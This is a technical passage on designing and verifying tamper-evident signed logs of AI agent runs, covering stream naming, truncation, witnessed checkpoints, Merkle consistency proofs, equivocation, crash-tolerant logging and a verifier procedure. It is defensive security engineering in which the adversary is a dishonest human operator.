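"x/01" + "23" + "genesis" = "x/0123genesis".

The two sessions would have the same first link, even without a hash collision. In a format that kept the version and session only in an unsigned header, the employee could change the header from the first pair to the second and the first link would still match. Msebenzi calls this cross-session splicing. It would do less damage in Msebenzi's own format, where the signature on each record also covers the version and session as separate fields.

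The JSON object prevents the ambiguity because each value has its own field name and quotation marks. Putting each value's length in front of it would also work, since the first pair would then begin with a 3 and the second with a 4. *chain* uses a length this way when it hashes an event, putting a fixed tag and the length of the event's canonical bytes before the bytes themselves.

The tag identifies the purpose of the hash, so that bytes produced for one protocol cannot pass as bytes from another. Sahu's signatures have no such tag, and the draft lists this as an open issue.

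Some formats use the same first link for every log. *events* (2026), a Go package that logs work sessions in code repositories, defines one constant for all its streams. According to Msebenzi, a compliance profile for agent receipts called Asqav starts each chain with an all-zero hash. A shared constant doesn't distinguish one log from another, so these formats depend entirely on a name inside the first entry. That is sufficient if the recorder's signature covers the name, as it does in run-0417.

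### Who compares the name with the expected one

Msebenzi's verification steps recompute the first link from the session identifier in the record itself and do not compare that identifier with a name supplied by the caller. If the operator supplies the log for run-0416, the verifier computes the first link for "run-0416", finds that it matches, and can go on to return VALID. The steps also never compare the session identifiers of different records, although the draft defines a chain as belonging to one session.

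The draft acknowledges part of this gap, stating that the chain does not address replay of a whole chain and that anyone who needs a fresh log must establish freshness by other means. The caller therefore has to compare the session identifier in every record with the expected one. The match should be exact, because a check for identifiers beginning with "run-0417" would also accept "run-04170".

*chain* also leaves the caller to check that the log is the right one. Its function for verifying a run takes the record and the keyring, and returns the events if every check passes. The signed checkpoint names the log, but the function has no argument for the expected name. The package does check the name for snapshots, which are saved summaries of a stream's state, and does not open one whose signed claim names a different stream.

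TrustFabric's *Checkpoint format* (2025) describes a function for reading checkpoints that takes the expected name as an argument and returns an error if the signed checkpoint contains any other name. This is better than returning the name for the programmer to check, which is easy to forget, because programmers can't call the function without supplying a name. The check would still be worthless if a careless programmer read the name from the file and passed it back to the function.

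### Names in system logs and transparency logs

Network engineers dealt with this problem long before AI agents. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) added signatures to syslog, the standard protocol for sending log messages from computers and network devices to a collector. The signer periodically sends a signed block containing the hashes of recent messages. Message numbers restart at 1 after each reboot, so a device that has rebooted twice may have signed three different messages numbered 5 with the same key.

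Each block therefore carries a reboot session identifier, a number of up to ten digits that should never repeat or decrease. The signer can save a counter and add one at each reboot. It can also use the number of seconds since 1970, but then two reboots within one second would get the same identifier. A signer that cannot guarantee an increase must use 0 for every session. Kelsey and colleagues warn that frequent reboots can make it impossible to verify the order of messages.

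A counter that rises by one with each session can also help the auditor notice missing logs. An auditor who has sessions 41 and 43 can infer that there was a session 42, whereas times and random identifiers don't reveal a gap.

Two devices can both have a session 42, so the session number alone does not identify a session. Kelsey and colleagues also identify the signer by its host name, application name and process identifier. Software that reviews stored logs separates the signed blocks by signer, session and message group before sorting them by message number, so that it does not mix messages from different sessions.

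Transparency logs are append-only logs that outsiders can audit. Their checkpoints begin with a line called the origin, which names the log. *Transparency Log Checkpoints*, a C2SP specification, recommends a name in the form of a web address, such as "example.com/log42". Because the operator controls the domain, two logs are unlikely to share a name by accident, but clients must not assume that the address works.

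TrustFabric explains that the origin prevents two logs from producing identical checkpoints. Two empty logs, for example, have the same size and root hash. If one operator signed both logs' checkpoints with the same key and no origin, a verifier would accept a checkpoint from either log as one from the other.

*Transparency Log Checkpoints* also recommends that the log's key name match the origin. If every log has its own key, pinning that key is enough to identify the log. Similarly, if the operator generates a new key pair for each agent run, the auditor can identify a run by pinning its key. But if the auditor pins only the long-term key that certifies the run keys, each certificate has to cover the run's name as well as its public key. Otherwise the operator could substitute run-0416, with its own properly certified key.

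*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), another draft, identifies a log by its producer and a log identifier together, both in the signed header of each checkpoint. Two companies can therefore each have a log called run-0417 without confusion. The key is not part of the name, so the log keeps its identity when the producer changes keys. The producer must announce the change in a log entry made under the old key before using the new one.

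Mih cautions that none of this shows that the log is the producer's only one. Msebenzi describes Asqav as requiring one continuous chain for each agent, which makes it harder to hide a log. Run-0416, run-0417 and run-0418 would then be consecutive parts of the same chain, so the operator could not leave out run-0417 without breaking the chain. But an auditor interested in one run would also have to receive entries from the others, which may concern other customers. Where customers share an agent, one log per run seems more practical, provided that someone independent of the operator keeps a list of the runs.

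### How the caller learns the name

The expected name, like the pinned key, has to come from outside the log. An auditor often knows about an incident but not the name of the run that caused it. If she asks the operator which run deleted the table and the operator answers "run-0416", the verifier will compare the operator's log with the operator's answer, and the check will pass even if a different run deleted the table.

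A better source is the job record, which is kept by whatever started the run, such as a scheduler, a deployment system or an approved change request. Ideally the customer receives a copy when the run starts that lists the run's identifier, its purpose and the systems it will touch. A record that stays with the operator is weaker evidence, although a dishonest operator would still have to alter two systems consistently.

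The affected system may also have recorded the name. If the agent gives its run identifier whenever it connects to the customer's database, the database's own log can show that run-0417 opened the connection that deleted the table. The auditor can then find the name in that log without asking the operator.

The customer can get stronger protection by choosing a nonce, a random value used only once, before the run. The customer keeps a copy, and the recorder writes the nonce into entry 0 as part of the stream identifier. An older log would contain the right 128-bit nonce by chance with probability $2^{-128}$, so the operator cannot reuse one. The operator also cannot prepare a harmless log ahead of time, as it could if the identifier were a predictable name like "run-0417". This is one way to provide the freshness that Msebenzi leaves to the parties.

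A nonce shows that the recorder signed entry 0 after the customer chose the value, but not that the entries describe the run the customer cares about. The operator could start two runs with the same nonce and supply the log that looks better. The two logs would be different histories under one identifier, and exposing them requires records held by an outside party.

Supplying a nonce for each run may also be impractical for a customer whose agents run thousands of times a day. The customer could choose one nonce each morning and let the operator add a run number to it. Logs from earlier days would still fail verification, but the operator could swap the logs of two runs from the same day unless the customer also knew each run's number.

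### Restarts and rotated files

Suppose the recorder crashes after writing entry 2 of run-0417. If it restarts with a new entry 0 under the same name, two logs will match the expected identifier. An auditor who finds both cannot tell whether the recorder crashed or the operator is keeping two versions.

The recorder can avoid this by resuming the old chain if it has saved its position. For long-lived streams, *chain* has a recorder that saves signed checkpoints as the log grows. After a restart, it takes the latest checkpoint, adds the events written since, and continues. If the recorder cannot recover its position, it should open a new stream with a name such as "run-0417/restart-1". The opening entry should name the old stream and include the hash of the last entry that survived, so an auditor can see where the record breaks off and resumes.

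Even without crashes, an agent that runs for months will need more than one file. Operators usually rotate logs, closing one file and continuing in the next. Suppose the operator rotates the log of run-0417 after entry 2, so that the first file contains entries 0 to 2 and the second contains entries 3 to 5. Both files name run-0417, so the caller cannot tell from the name whether a file is the whole log or half of it.

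A hash chain can continue across the two files because entry 3 contains $h_2$, but the verifier has to join the files before checking them. Sahu's procedure would reject the second file on its own because the first line contains a previous hash, and Msebenzi's would reject it because the record in position 0 is numbered 3.

*chain*, by contrast, signs the finished segment when it rotates a stream and starts an empty tree under the same name. The verifier checks each segment independently, and only the sequence numbers connect them. The check within a segment requires the numbers to increase but doesn't require them to start at 0, so the caller has to confirm that the first segment starts at 0 and that the second continues where the first ended.

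Sequence numbers link log segments less reliably than hashes do. Suppose someone restored the recorder from a backup and it signed two different versions of entry 2. A segment that starts at entry 3 could follow either version if the verifier checked only the sequence numbers. If the later segment included a hash of the earlier one, it could follow only one version. Mih's checkpoints are linked this way, since each includes the size and commitment (the hash value that fixes the log's contents) of the previous checkpoint.

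### Sub-agents and concurrent writers

Agents can start other agents to do part of their work. Suppose the main agent in run-0417 had given the email to a helper agent with its own recorder. The helper's log needs its own name, perhaps "run-0417/mail", but the caller may not know that name before opening the main log.

The main log can supply the expected stream name and public key for a helper's log. The main agent's recorder writes both in a signed entry when the helper starts. The helper's opening entry contains the hash of that signed entry, and the main log records the helper's final hash when the helper finishes. After verifying the main log against its expected name, the caller can take the expected values for the helper's log from these entries. The operator cannot substitute a helper's log from another run, because its opening and final hashes would not match the main log.

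These hashes also show that everything in the helper's log came after the main log's start entry and before its finish entry. If the main agent queried the database while the helper was sending the email, the hashes don't show which happened first, and the auditor can only compare the two recorders' clocks.

Two recorders that write to the same chain cause a different problem. If both read $h_2$ as the latest hash at the same moment, each writes an entry 3 with $h_2$ as its previous hash and a valid signature. Whichever entry comes second in the file fails the link check, because its previous hash should be the hash of the entry before it. Sahu therefore assumes one writer per chain and recommends that each signer keep its own log.

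An operator can also send all the agents' calls through one recorder, which writes them in a single order. This is easier for the auditor, but every agent has to wait for the same recorder. Separate logs avoid the wait but require more names. *events* keeps separate identifiers for the stream, the session, the program that produced the events and the working copy of the code in which it ran.

An investigator who has several logs will probably want a single timeline. Sahu leaves merging to the verifier's side and forbids rewriting lines to do it. The investigator should therefore verify each log separately and build the timeline from copies of the entries.

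In signed syslog, each signer numbers its signed blocks in one sequence across all message groups, including groups it sends to different collectors. Kelsey and colleagues say that a reader can use these numbers to work out roughly the order of messages across groups. The count starts again after each reboot. It also covers only one signer, so it cannot order the logs of two separate recorders.

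## How can the verifier tell that a log has been cut short?

A log can be signed with the right key and carry the right stream identifier but still be missing its final entries. If the storage firm's employee deletes entries 4 and 5 of run-0417 to hide the table deletion, the remaining four-entry file still passes every check.

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call removing a log's latest entries a truncation attack. They consider it realistic because an intruder wants to erase the record of the moments before the break-in. By their analysis, Schneier and Kelsey's design, Bellare and Yee's design and Logcrypt are all vulnerable to it.

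### Why a shortened chain still verifies

Let $e_0, \dots, e_{n-1}$ be the entries of a log. The verifier checks that $e_0$ is a proper first entry, which we can write as $F(e_0)$. For each later entry it checks the signature, the stream identifier, the sequence number and the previous hash. These checks involve only that entry and the one before it, so we can write them together as $C(e_{i-1}, e_i)$. The log passes if

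$$F(e_0) \;\text{ and }\; C(e_{i-1}, e_i) \;\text{ for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n-1.$$

If someone removes every entry from $e_k$ onward but leaves at least one entry, the shorter log has to satisfy $F(e_0)$ and $C(e_{i-1}, e_i)$ for $i$ from 1 to $k-1$. The full log already satisfied all of these conditions, so every non-empty prefix of a valid hash chain is also a valid hash chain.

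A better check of the same bytes would not detect the missing entries, because the four-entry file is identical to the one on the recorder's disk just after the agent sent the email, when the log was unaltered and up to date. A verifier returns the same answer for the same inputs, so it must accept both files or reject both.

Msebenzi requires every format in the draft's family to make the removal of any record "detectable from the records alone", but a hash chain alone cannot show that its last record was removed. Sahu more accurately describes the failure to detect truncation as a general limit of chains without an outside anchor.

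### The closing entry

Entry 5 of run-0417 is a closing entry, which marks the log as finished. If the caller sets the verifier to treat a log as complete only when it ends with a closing entry, the four-entry file no longer passes as complete. The employee can't fix this by moving entry 5 to directly after entry 3, because entry 5 has the wrong number for that position and contains $h_4$ instead of $h_3$. She also can't write a new closing entry without the recorder's key.

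The caller has to require a signed checkpoint at the end of the log, because leaving it out breaks no signature or link. In Msebenzi's format, this checkpoint is optional and contains the session identifier, the number of records and the hash of the last one. The verifier checks it only if it is present. If the employee removes the last two records but leaves the checkpoint, the check fails because the checkpoint lists a count of six and the file has four records. If she also removes the checkpoint, the verifier can return VALID.

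Making the checkpoint compulsory would only partly solve this, because it has no field that marks the log as finished. If the recorder had also signed a checkpoint after the email, with a count of 4, the employee could attach that checkpoint to the shortened file.

*chain* has a similar gap, even though its record of a run always includes a signed checkpoint and the number of events must equal the signed size. A program can seal a stream at any time and then continue adding events. A record of run-0417 sealed after the email would be a valid record of four events. The signed bytes therefore need to mark the end of the stream, and the verifier should reject any log that continues after that mark.

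An operator could also withhold the last segment file of a rotated log without affecting the others, because *chain* checks each segment separately. To prevent this, the recorder could end every segment except the last with a signed entry indicating that another will follow.

The same problem arises when someone shortens an encrypted file. The STREAM construction, which Hoang and colleagues published in 2015, splits a file into segments and encrypts each one with a value that includes its position and a flag. The flag is 1 for the final segment and 0 for the rest. The recipient decrypts whichever segment comes last with the flag set to 1. If someone has cut the file, that segment was encrypted with the flag set to 0, so decryption fails.

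In STREAM, the recipient can't forget to check for the ending, because the check is part of decryption. This design is hard to apply to a recorder, which signs each entry before anyone knows whether another will follow. An encryption program can hold back one segment until more data arrives or the input ends, but a recorder that held back an entry would lose it in a crash. Logs therefore need a separate closing entry.

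Someone who holds the signing key can cut a log short and still give it a closing entry. The operator could sign a new entry 4 that says "close", attach it to entry 3, and deliver a five-entry log with a proper ending. In Ma and Tsudik's design, the recorder changes its key after each entry and erases the last key when it closes the log, so an intruder who arrives afterwards cannot sign a different ending. An operator who had kept a copy of the keys could still sign one.

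### Evidence kept outside the log

The caller needs outside evidence if the operator might be dishonest. Outside evidence is also needed if the run crashed or is still in progress, because the log then has no closing entry to check. Sahu's minimum is a checkpoint that names the log and gives its entry count and latest hash. Suppose a witness received such a checkpoint for run-0417 just after the recorder wrote entry 4. The count is 5, because numbering starts at 0, and the latest hash is $h_4$.

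| Log supplied | Comparison with the witness's checkpoint | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 0 to 3 | One entry too few | Entry 4 is missing |
| Entries 0 to 3 and a newly signed "close" as entry 4 | Count matches, hash does not | Someone with the key has replaced an entry |
| Entries 0 to 4 | Count and hash match | Nothing up to entry 4 is missing, but there may be later entries |
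| Entries 0 to 5 | The first five entries match | The witness confirms entries 0 to 4 only |

The caller can tell from the witnessed count that the four-entry log has been cut short, but not what entry 5 contained. The witness must also keep the hash because someone with the key can add entries until the count matches. With only the hash, the caller would know that the four-entry log lacked the witnessed entry, but not how many entries were missing.

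The witness in Halo-record, Kuan's logging package, never receives the records' contents. Verification depends more on the witness there than in run-0417, because the package's chain has no signatures. An example command in the documentation writes the witness's data to a local file beside the log. This is convenient for a trial, but an intruder who can cut the log can probably edit that file too.

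The customer can keep checkpoints outside the operator's control by saving each one as it arrives. The recorder's signature prevents the operator from claiming that the customer made up the number. An auditor who had no contact with the operator before the incident could instead rely on a witness's countersignature, if she has reason to trust the witness.

A timestamp token is a signed statement from a time-stamping service that a hash existed by a certain time. Sahu suggests getting tokens for a log's latest hash. A token would show that the entries up to that hash existed by that time, but not that the log ended there. If the operator has the only copy of the token, whoever cuts the log can also discard the token.

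A transparency service keeps a public append-only log where operators can register their checkpoints. The auditor can search it for run-0417, so she doesn't need the operator to tell her that a checkpoint exists. Msebenzi forbids operators to describe records anchored this way as attested by a third party, because the service has no information about the agent's action.

The caller should ask the witness or service directly for the latest checkpoint. Otherwise, an operator who wanted to hide the table deletion could hand over a genuine countersigned checkpoint from just after the email, with a count of 4, and the four-entry log would match it.

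Deleting the entire log is the extreme case of truncation. Ma and Tsudik's recorder registers each new log with a trusted machine before using it, so an intruder cannot delete the file and claim it never existed. For run-0417, the customer's copy of the job record serves the same purpose.

### Proving that a log has only grown

Suppose the witness has the checkpoint for five entries and receives one for six. Before countersigning, it should confirm that the new log begins with the same five entries. With a hash chain, the operator would send entry 5 and the witness would check that it contains $h_4$. If the log had grown by 10,000 entries, the witness would need all 10,000.

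A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper. A consistency proof is a short list of hashes showing that an earlier tree is a prefix of a later one. Let $a_i$ be the leaf hash of entry $i$ and $R_n$ the root of the tree over the first $n$ entries. Leaving out the prefixes that distinguish leaves from other nodes, the two roots are

$$R_5 = H(R_4, a_4), \qquad R_6 = H(R_4, H(a_4, a_5)).$$

The operator sends $R_4$, $a_4$ and $a_5$. The witness recomputes $R_5$ with the first equation and compares it with the root it saved earlier. It then recomputes $R_6$ with the second equation and compares it with the root in the new checkpoint. Both equations contain the same $R_4$ and $a_4$, which fix the first five entries.

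Suppose the operator had changed entry 3 before computing the new root. The new tree would contain a different value in place of $R_4$. If the operator sent the old value, the second equation would fail, and if it sent the new value, the first would fail. To satisfy both, the operator would have to find a hash collision.

The number of hashes in a proof grows with the logarithm of the log's size, and the witness never sees the entries' contents. *chain* can put the proof and both signed checkpoints in one file, so a third party who trusts the signing key can check the log's growth without needing any of its events.

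Consistency proofs are easy to implement incorrectly. *The Agent Record* reports that its verifier accepted forged proofs for trees with more than $2^{32}$ entries. The verifier repeatedly halved the tree size with a bitwise shift, which in some programming languages first truncates the number to 32 bits. A size of $2^{32}+1$ became 1, so the loop ended before the step that tied the old root to the new tree, and the final check still passed. The bug matters even though few agents will ever write four billion entries, because the party under suspicion supplies the tree size. The draft now requires verifiers to check that the size is in range and to use integer division.

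### Two histories of the same run

An operator with the signing key can also give different people different versions of a log, which is called equivocation. Suppose the auditor gets all six entries of run-0417 and the customer gets a five-entry version, in which a closing entry follows the email. Both versions have the right key and name, unbroken links and a proper ending, so someone who holds only one version cannot detect the equivocation, as Msebenzi acknowledges.

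The auditor and the customer can compare checkpoints to find out whether the operator has shown them different histories. The auditor has a checkpoint for six entries and the customer has one for five, so they ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two. The operator can't produce one because the fifth entry is "delete table" in one history and "close" in the other.

A missing proof is suspicious but not conclusive, because the operator could blame a technical failure. Two signed checkpoints with the same stream identifier and size but different roots are much better evidence. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the same key signed both. The checkpoints prove that there are two histories but not why, since someone could have stolen the key or restored an honest recorder from an old backup.

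Witnesses can make this comparison regularly. In *The Agent Record*, a witness:

1. fetches the latest checkpoint and checks the registry's signature
2. checks a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that it saw itself
3. countersigns the registry's address, the log's name, the size and the root
4. publishes the countersignature somewhere the registry cannot write.

The first time a witness sees a log, it has no earlier checkpoint to compare with the current one, so its first countersignature shows only that the registry signed that checkpoint. A registry can also sign a checkpoint after rewriting its history. A registry could return the witness to this state by renaming the log, and an intruder could do it by deleting the witness's saved data. The draft forbids verifiers from reporting a log as witnessed based on a first observation.

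If the proof fails, the witness publishes a refusal. Refusals look much like countersignatures and repeat the same size and root, so a poorly written program could count one as support for the log. Under the draft, verifiers are to treat a refusal as evidence against the checkpoint. Refusals carry no signature, so someone could presumably forge one to discredit an honest log, but the draft requires the record to include enough data for others to recheck the registry's own signature.

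According to the draft, witnesses can detect a rewrite unless they all collude. But a registry could show witnesses A and B different histories from the beginning, and each would see a log that only grows. To detect this, someone has to compare what the two witnesses published.

A customer can reduce this risk by requiring countersignatures from a majority of a fixed list of witnesses. If there are three witnesses and two must countersign, any two pairs share at least one witness. That witness would have to countersign both histories, and an honest witness would refuse because the histories are inconsistent. If the customer accepted a single countersignature, the operator could use a different witness for each history.

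### Entries written after the last checkpoint

If the witness's latest checkpoint for run-0417 covers five entries, the operator can remove entry 5 without contradicting that checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints leave fewer entries that can be removed this way. If an agent writes $\lambda$ entries per minute and the witness issues a checkpoint every $T$ minutes, the number of uncovered entries rises to about $\lambda T$ just before each checkpoint and averages about half that.

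The intrusion at Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days, or about 2.4 per minute, according to Kuan in Help Net Security. At that rate, a checkpoint every five minutes would leave about 12 actions uncovered at the end of each interval. In *The Agent Record*, the registry and its witnesses both work on five-minute cycles, so an entry could wait almost ten minutes for a countersignature, leaving about 24 actions uncovered. Agents often act in bursts, during which the number would be much higher.

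A short run can end before its first checkpoint if checkpoints are spaced by number of entries. *chain* lets the operator choose how many events to record between automatic checkpoints. If the operator chose 100, run-0417 would finish without any checkpoint unless the program requested one at the end. An automatic checkpoint can also fail without stopping the recorder, and *chain* discards the error unless the programmer has added a function to handle it. A witness that expects checkpoints on a schedule would detect that they were missing.

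Checkpointing every entry would leave almost no entries open to undetected removal, but the recorder would have to contact the witness after every tool call, which would also reveal how busy the agent was. It seems more sensible to checkpoint routine calls in batches and dangerous ones individually. Before the agent deletes a table, for example, the recorder could log the planned deletion and wait for the witness to acknowledge a checkpoint that covers that entry. However, the agent could not then delete anything while the witness was offline.

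Msebenzi describes a weaker precaution: withholding a tool's result from the agent if the recorder fails to record it. This stops the agent from acting on an unrecorded result, but the tool call has already happened.

A signed receipt can cover an event until the next checkpoint does. *The Agent Record* recommends that a registry return one whenever it accepts an event. If the event never appears under a later checkpoint, whoever has the receipt can publish it as evidence of the omission. In run-0417, a customer with a receipt for entry 5 could show that the five-entry log was incomplete.

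The recorder could also write entries at a fixed rate, so that outsiders know how many to expect. Ma and Tsudik reject this for general logging because most systems record events as they occur, and a fixed rate would waste computing power and storage. But for an agent's recorder, one extra entry per minute would use very little of either. If the customer's database showed that the agent was still connected at 14:30, a log that ended at 14:05 would be about 25 entries short.

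### Can a crash be distinguished from a deliberate cut?

The log contains the same four entries, 0 to 3, whether the recorder loses power after entry 3 or an employee deletes the last two entries. It has no closing entry in either case.

Ma and Tsudik tried to make deliberate cuts detectable from the logging machine's own data. Their recorder keeps a single running tag for the whole log instead of a separate tag for each entry. In simplified form, it computes

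$$\mu_i = H(\mu_{i-1}, \text{MAC}_{A_i}(e_i)),$$

and then erases $\mu_{i-1}$, the entry's own MAC and the key $A_i$. An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds $\mu_4$. To present a log that ends at entry 3, she needs $\mu_3$, which she cannot recover from $\mu_4$ without inverting the hash function. But if she has a backup of the machine from just after entry 3, it contains $\mu_3$, and she can restore it.

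Checking these MACs requires a secret key, so Ma and Tsudik also proposed a version with public-key signatures and tested three signature schemes. Hartung (2017) broke two of them in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes* and found flaws in their security proofs. The third was the slowest in Ma and Tsudik's tests, taking 30 milliseconds to sign an entry and update the key, compared with about 6 for the fastest.

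Crashes cause a further problem for running tags. Updating a tag means writing the new value and deleting the old one, and an operating system may do these steps in either order. After a power failure, the old tag may be gone and the new one not yet on disk. The verifier has to tolerate some such damage, or it would reject untampered logs after crashes.

Blass and Noubir (2017), in *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance*, showed that attackers can exploit a logging system's tolerance of crashes. In their crash attack, an intruder removes entries and then crashes the machine, leaving the log in the same state as a real power failure would. An investigator therefore can't rule out tampering by confirming that the machine crashed.

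The logging scheme SLiC encrypts each entry and writes it to a pseudo-random position in the file. Suppose the six positions in the file for run-0417 contain entries 2, 5, 0, 4, 1 and 3, in that order. An intruder who deletes the last two positions removes entries 1 and 3. The verifier can recompute the positions, so it finds that entries 1 and 3 are missing while 4 and 5 survived, whereas a real crash would have removed the latest entries.

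To imitate a crash that hides the table deletion, the intruder would have to remove exactly entries 4 and 5. If she chose two of the six positions at random, her chance would be

$$\frac{1}{\binom{6}{2}} = \frac{1}{15}.$$

That is uncomfortably high for such a short log, but if she had to pick the last ten entries out of 1,000, the chance would be less than one in $10^{23}$.

SLiC assumes that the intruder sees the file only once. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) considers an insider who can read the file after every entry. The insider can compare successive versions to learn where each new entry went, and then return the file to an earlier state. The paper shows that a verifier's secret key alone cannot prevent this, and that the recorder needs a small protected memory that the insider cannot read until she takes over the machine.

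Their design keeps two keys in that memory, one that changes with every entry and another that changes at random intervals. To return the log to its state after entry 3, the insider also needs the keys from that time, and she is likely to fail if the second key has changed since. Unlike SLiC, the design leaves the entries unencrypted and in order, so investigators can search the log without first recovering the whole file.

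A crash can also explain only a limited loss. Avizheh and colleagues base the limit on the number of entries that could have been in temporary memory at the time, which an engineer can estimate for a particular machine. If that number is 5 and the last surviving entry is number 100, their verifier treats entries 96 to 105 as unreliable. An ordinary crash would not explain 500 missing entries. *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (Blass and Noubir, 2019) addresses the related problem of recovering log data after a crash while protecting old entries from an intruder.

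An agent's operator will probably find it simpler to save entries to disk before sending a checkpoint that covers them. *chain* similarly saves its proof data before signing each checkpoint. If run-0417's recorder saves entries first and the witness has a count of 5, a power failure cannot explain a four-entry log, because entry 4 was already on disk. Either the disk failed or someone removed the entry. If the log has five entries and no closing entry, it agrees with the checkpoint, and the investigator cannot tell whether the recorder crashed before writing entry 5 or someone deleted it.

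## What does the verifier check, in what order, and what may it answer?

A verifier has to check the key, the stream identifier, the links and the end of the log in one procedure, with rules for what to answer when a check fails. Most steps in the procedure below come from Sahu, Msebenzi or the Go package *chain*, but none of the three includes all of them.

```
verify(log, pinned_keys, expected_stream, checkpoint, require_complete)

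 1  if no pinned key is available, or expected_stream is missing:
        return NOT CHECKED
 2  if there is a checkpoint, and its signature fails under the
    pinned keys or it names another stream:
        return NOT CHECKED
 3  if the log has no entries: return NOT CHECKED

 4  for each entry i in file order, starting at i = 0:
 5      parse entry i strictly; on failure return REJECTED at i
 6      if its format version is unknown: return NOT CHECKED at i
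 7      if its key is not in pinned_keys: return REJECTED at i
 8      if its stream is not expected_stream: return REJECTED at i
 9      if its sequence number is not i: return REJECTED at i
10      if its previous hash is not h[i-1]: return REJECTED at i
        (entry 0 must have no previous hash)
11      if its signature fails under the pinned key: return REJECTED at i
12      if entry i-1 was a closing entry: return REJECTED at i
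13      compute h[i]

14  n = number of entries
15  if there is a checkpoint with count <= n, and its hash is not
    h[count-1]: return REJECTED
16  if entry n-1 is a closing entry:
        if there is a checkpoint with count > n: return REJECTED
        otherwise return VALID AND COMPLETE
17  return VALID PREFIX (as an error if require_complete is true)
```

Every answer also gives the last entry that passed and, after a failure, the reason. If `require_complete` is true, which is the safer default, the function reports a valid prefix to the calling program as an error, so the programmer can't overlook it. If it is false, as it would be for a run still in progress, the function returns the prefix as an ordinary result with its own label.

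The three sources cover these steps unevenly.

| Check | Sahu | Msebenzi | *chain* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing (5) | Line must parse, with fields of the right types | Also refuses duplicate names and numbers that lose precision | Refuses duplicate names, trailing bytes and any non-canonical encoding |
| Key (7) | Required, as the last of six steps | Compares thumbprints before the signature; pinning is optional | Checkpoint's key must be in the keyring |
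| Stream (8) | None | Recomputes the first link from the log's own name | One name throughout; the caller compares it |
| Sequence (9) | None | Number must equal position | Numbers must increase |
| Link (10) | Hash of the previous line | Hash of the previous entry's content | None; the events must rebuild the signed root |
| Signature (11) | On every entry | On every entry | On the checkpoint only |
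| End (14–17) | None | Checkpoint, if the file has one | Number of events must equal the signed size |

Line 16 requires a complete log to have a closing entry, which none of the three requires. Line 2 returns NOT CHECKED rather than REJECTED because the fault lies in the checkpoint. If it returned REJECTED, anyone could discredit a genuine log by sending the auditor a fake checkpoint.

### Why the checks run in this order

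The order of the checks determines which failure the verifier reports, and so where the investigator looks first. It does not affect whether a log passes, because a log has to pass every check.

The verifier parses the entry first because every other check reads fields from it. It checks the key next, and from then on it uses only the caller's copy of the key and ignores any copy in the file.

The verifier checks the stream name before the sequence and links because an auditor with the wrong file needs a different file rather than an explanation of its contents. The verifier has not yet checked the signature at this stage, so the name could have been altered, and the reason it reports for a rejection may not be the real fault. If the storage firm's employee overwrote "run-0417" with "run-0416" in a genuine entry, the verifier would correctly reject the entry but report that it came from the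 wrong stream, not that it had been edited.

The sequence check comes before the link check because a jump in the numbers points to a missing entry, whereas a wrong hash could have several causes. The link check comes before the signature check because hashing a short entry takes much less computation than verifying a signature. A verifier can therefore reject a huge file of rubbish with little computation.

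The verifier checks the end of the log last because a closing entry counts only if its signature is valid and the chain leading up to it is unbroken.

The verifier should also finish all its checks on one entry before starting the next. If the employee edits entry 4, the verifier will then find the bad signature on that entry first, and it can report that entries 0 to 3 passed every check. If it instead checked every link in the file before any signature, it would first find that the previous hash in entry 5 doesn't match entry 4, and it would report entry 5, which nobody has touched.

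Msebenzi includes two checks that run-0417's format has no fields for, or that add little to it. The verifier recomputes each record's hash of the request, which covers the tool and its arguments but not the outcome. In the draft, this hash is meant to be compared with a permission issued before the action, although no current recorder links to such a permission. The verifier also rejects a record whose time is earlier than a previous record's by more than a set margin. Without the margin, it would reject honest logs because clocks on different machines disagree.

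### Strict parsing and canonical bytes

A verifier rebuilds an entry's canonical bytes from the fields it has parsed. If two verifiers parse the same line differently, they check the signature against different bytes.

Sahu's draft fixes the order of the fields and sorts only the names inside the parameters alphabetically (strictly, by Unicode code point). In the draft's first test record, the parameters appear as "rule_id", "tier", "class" in the file, but as "class", "rule_id", "tier" in the signed bytes. Lists keep their order, because the order of a command's arguments matters. Msebenzi uses JCS, which sorts the names in every object. *chain* uses CBOR, a binary format with its own rules for deterministic encoding.

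Duplicate field names are the most dangerous source of disagreement between parsers. Suppose the employee adds a second "tool" field to entry 4, so the line contains "read table" followed by the recorder's original "delete table". Many JSON parsers keep the last value, so a verifier that uses one will hash the entry with "delete table", and the recorder's signature will pass. But if the auditor's log viewer keeps the first value, the auditor will see "read table".

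Msebenzi therefore requires the verifier to refuse any object with duplicate names, at any depth, before it computes a hash. The rule is essential in that format because the verifier computes the links from the parsed content, so without the rule they would pass as well. Sahu's procedure has no rule about duplicates. Its links cover the exact bytes of each line, so the extra field in entry 4 would break the link from entry 5, but a duplicate field added to the last line of a log could go unnoticed.

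Large whole numbers can change without warning when a program reads them. Many programs store JSON numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which can represent every whole number only up to $2^{53}$, so the next one, 9007199254740993, becomes 9007199254740992. If the recorder signs the exact number and the verifier rounds it, an unaltered entry fails verification. If both round, the employee can replace one number with the other in the file and the signature still passes.

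Msebenzi requires the verifier to refuse any number that changes when converted to floating point and back, including numbers too large to represent. The draft's reference software does not fully comply yet, because it refuses oversized integers but does not refuse a number such as 1e400, whose exponent makes it overflow.

Fractions are also risky because programs write them differently. Sahu recommends recording a quantity as a whole number of small units, such as cents, or as a string. *chain* warns that passing a whole number through a JSON decoder can change its CBOR encoding, because CBOR treats the integer 5 and the floating-point number 5.0 as different values.

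Sahu's format sorts field names by code point, while JCS sorts them by UTF-16 code units, the 16-bit pieces that some programming languages use for text, so the two can order non-ASCII names differently. Suppose a tool's parameters include one field named with the full-width letter "Ａ" (code point U+FF21) and another named with an emoji (U+1F600). Sorting by code point puts the letter first, because FF21 is smaller than 1F600. JCS puts the emoji first, because its first 16-bit piece is D83D, which is smaller than FF21. A programmer who used a JCS library to verify Sahu's format would get correct results until both kinds of name appeared together. Sahu advises operators to avoid non-ASCII names in the parameters for now.

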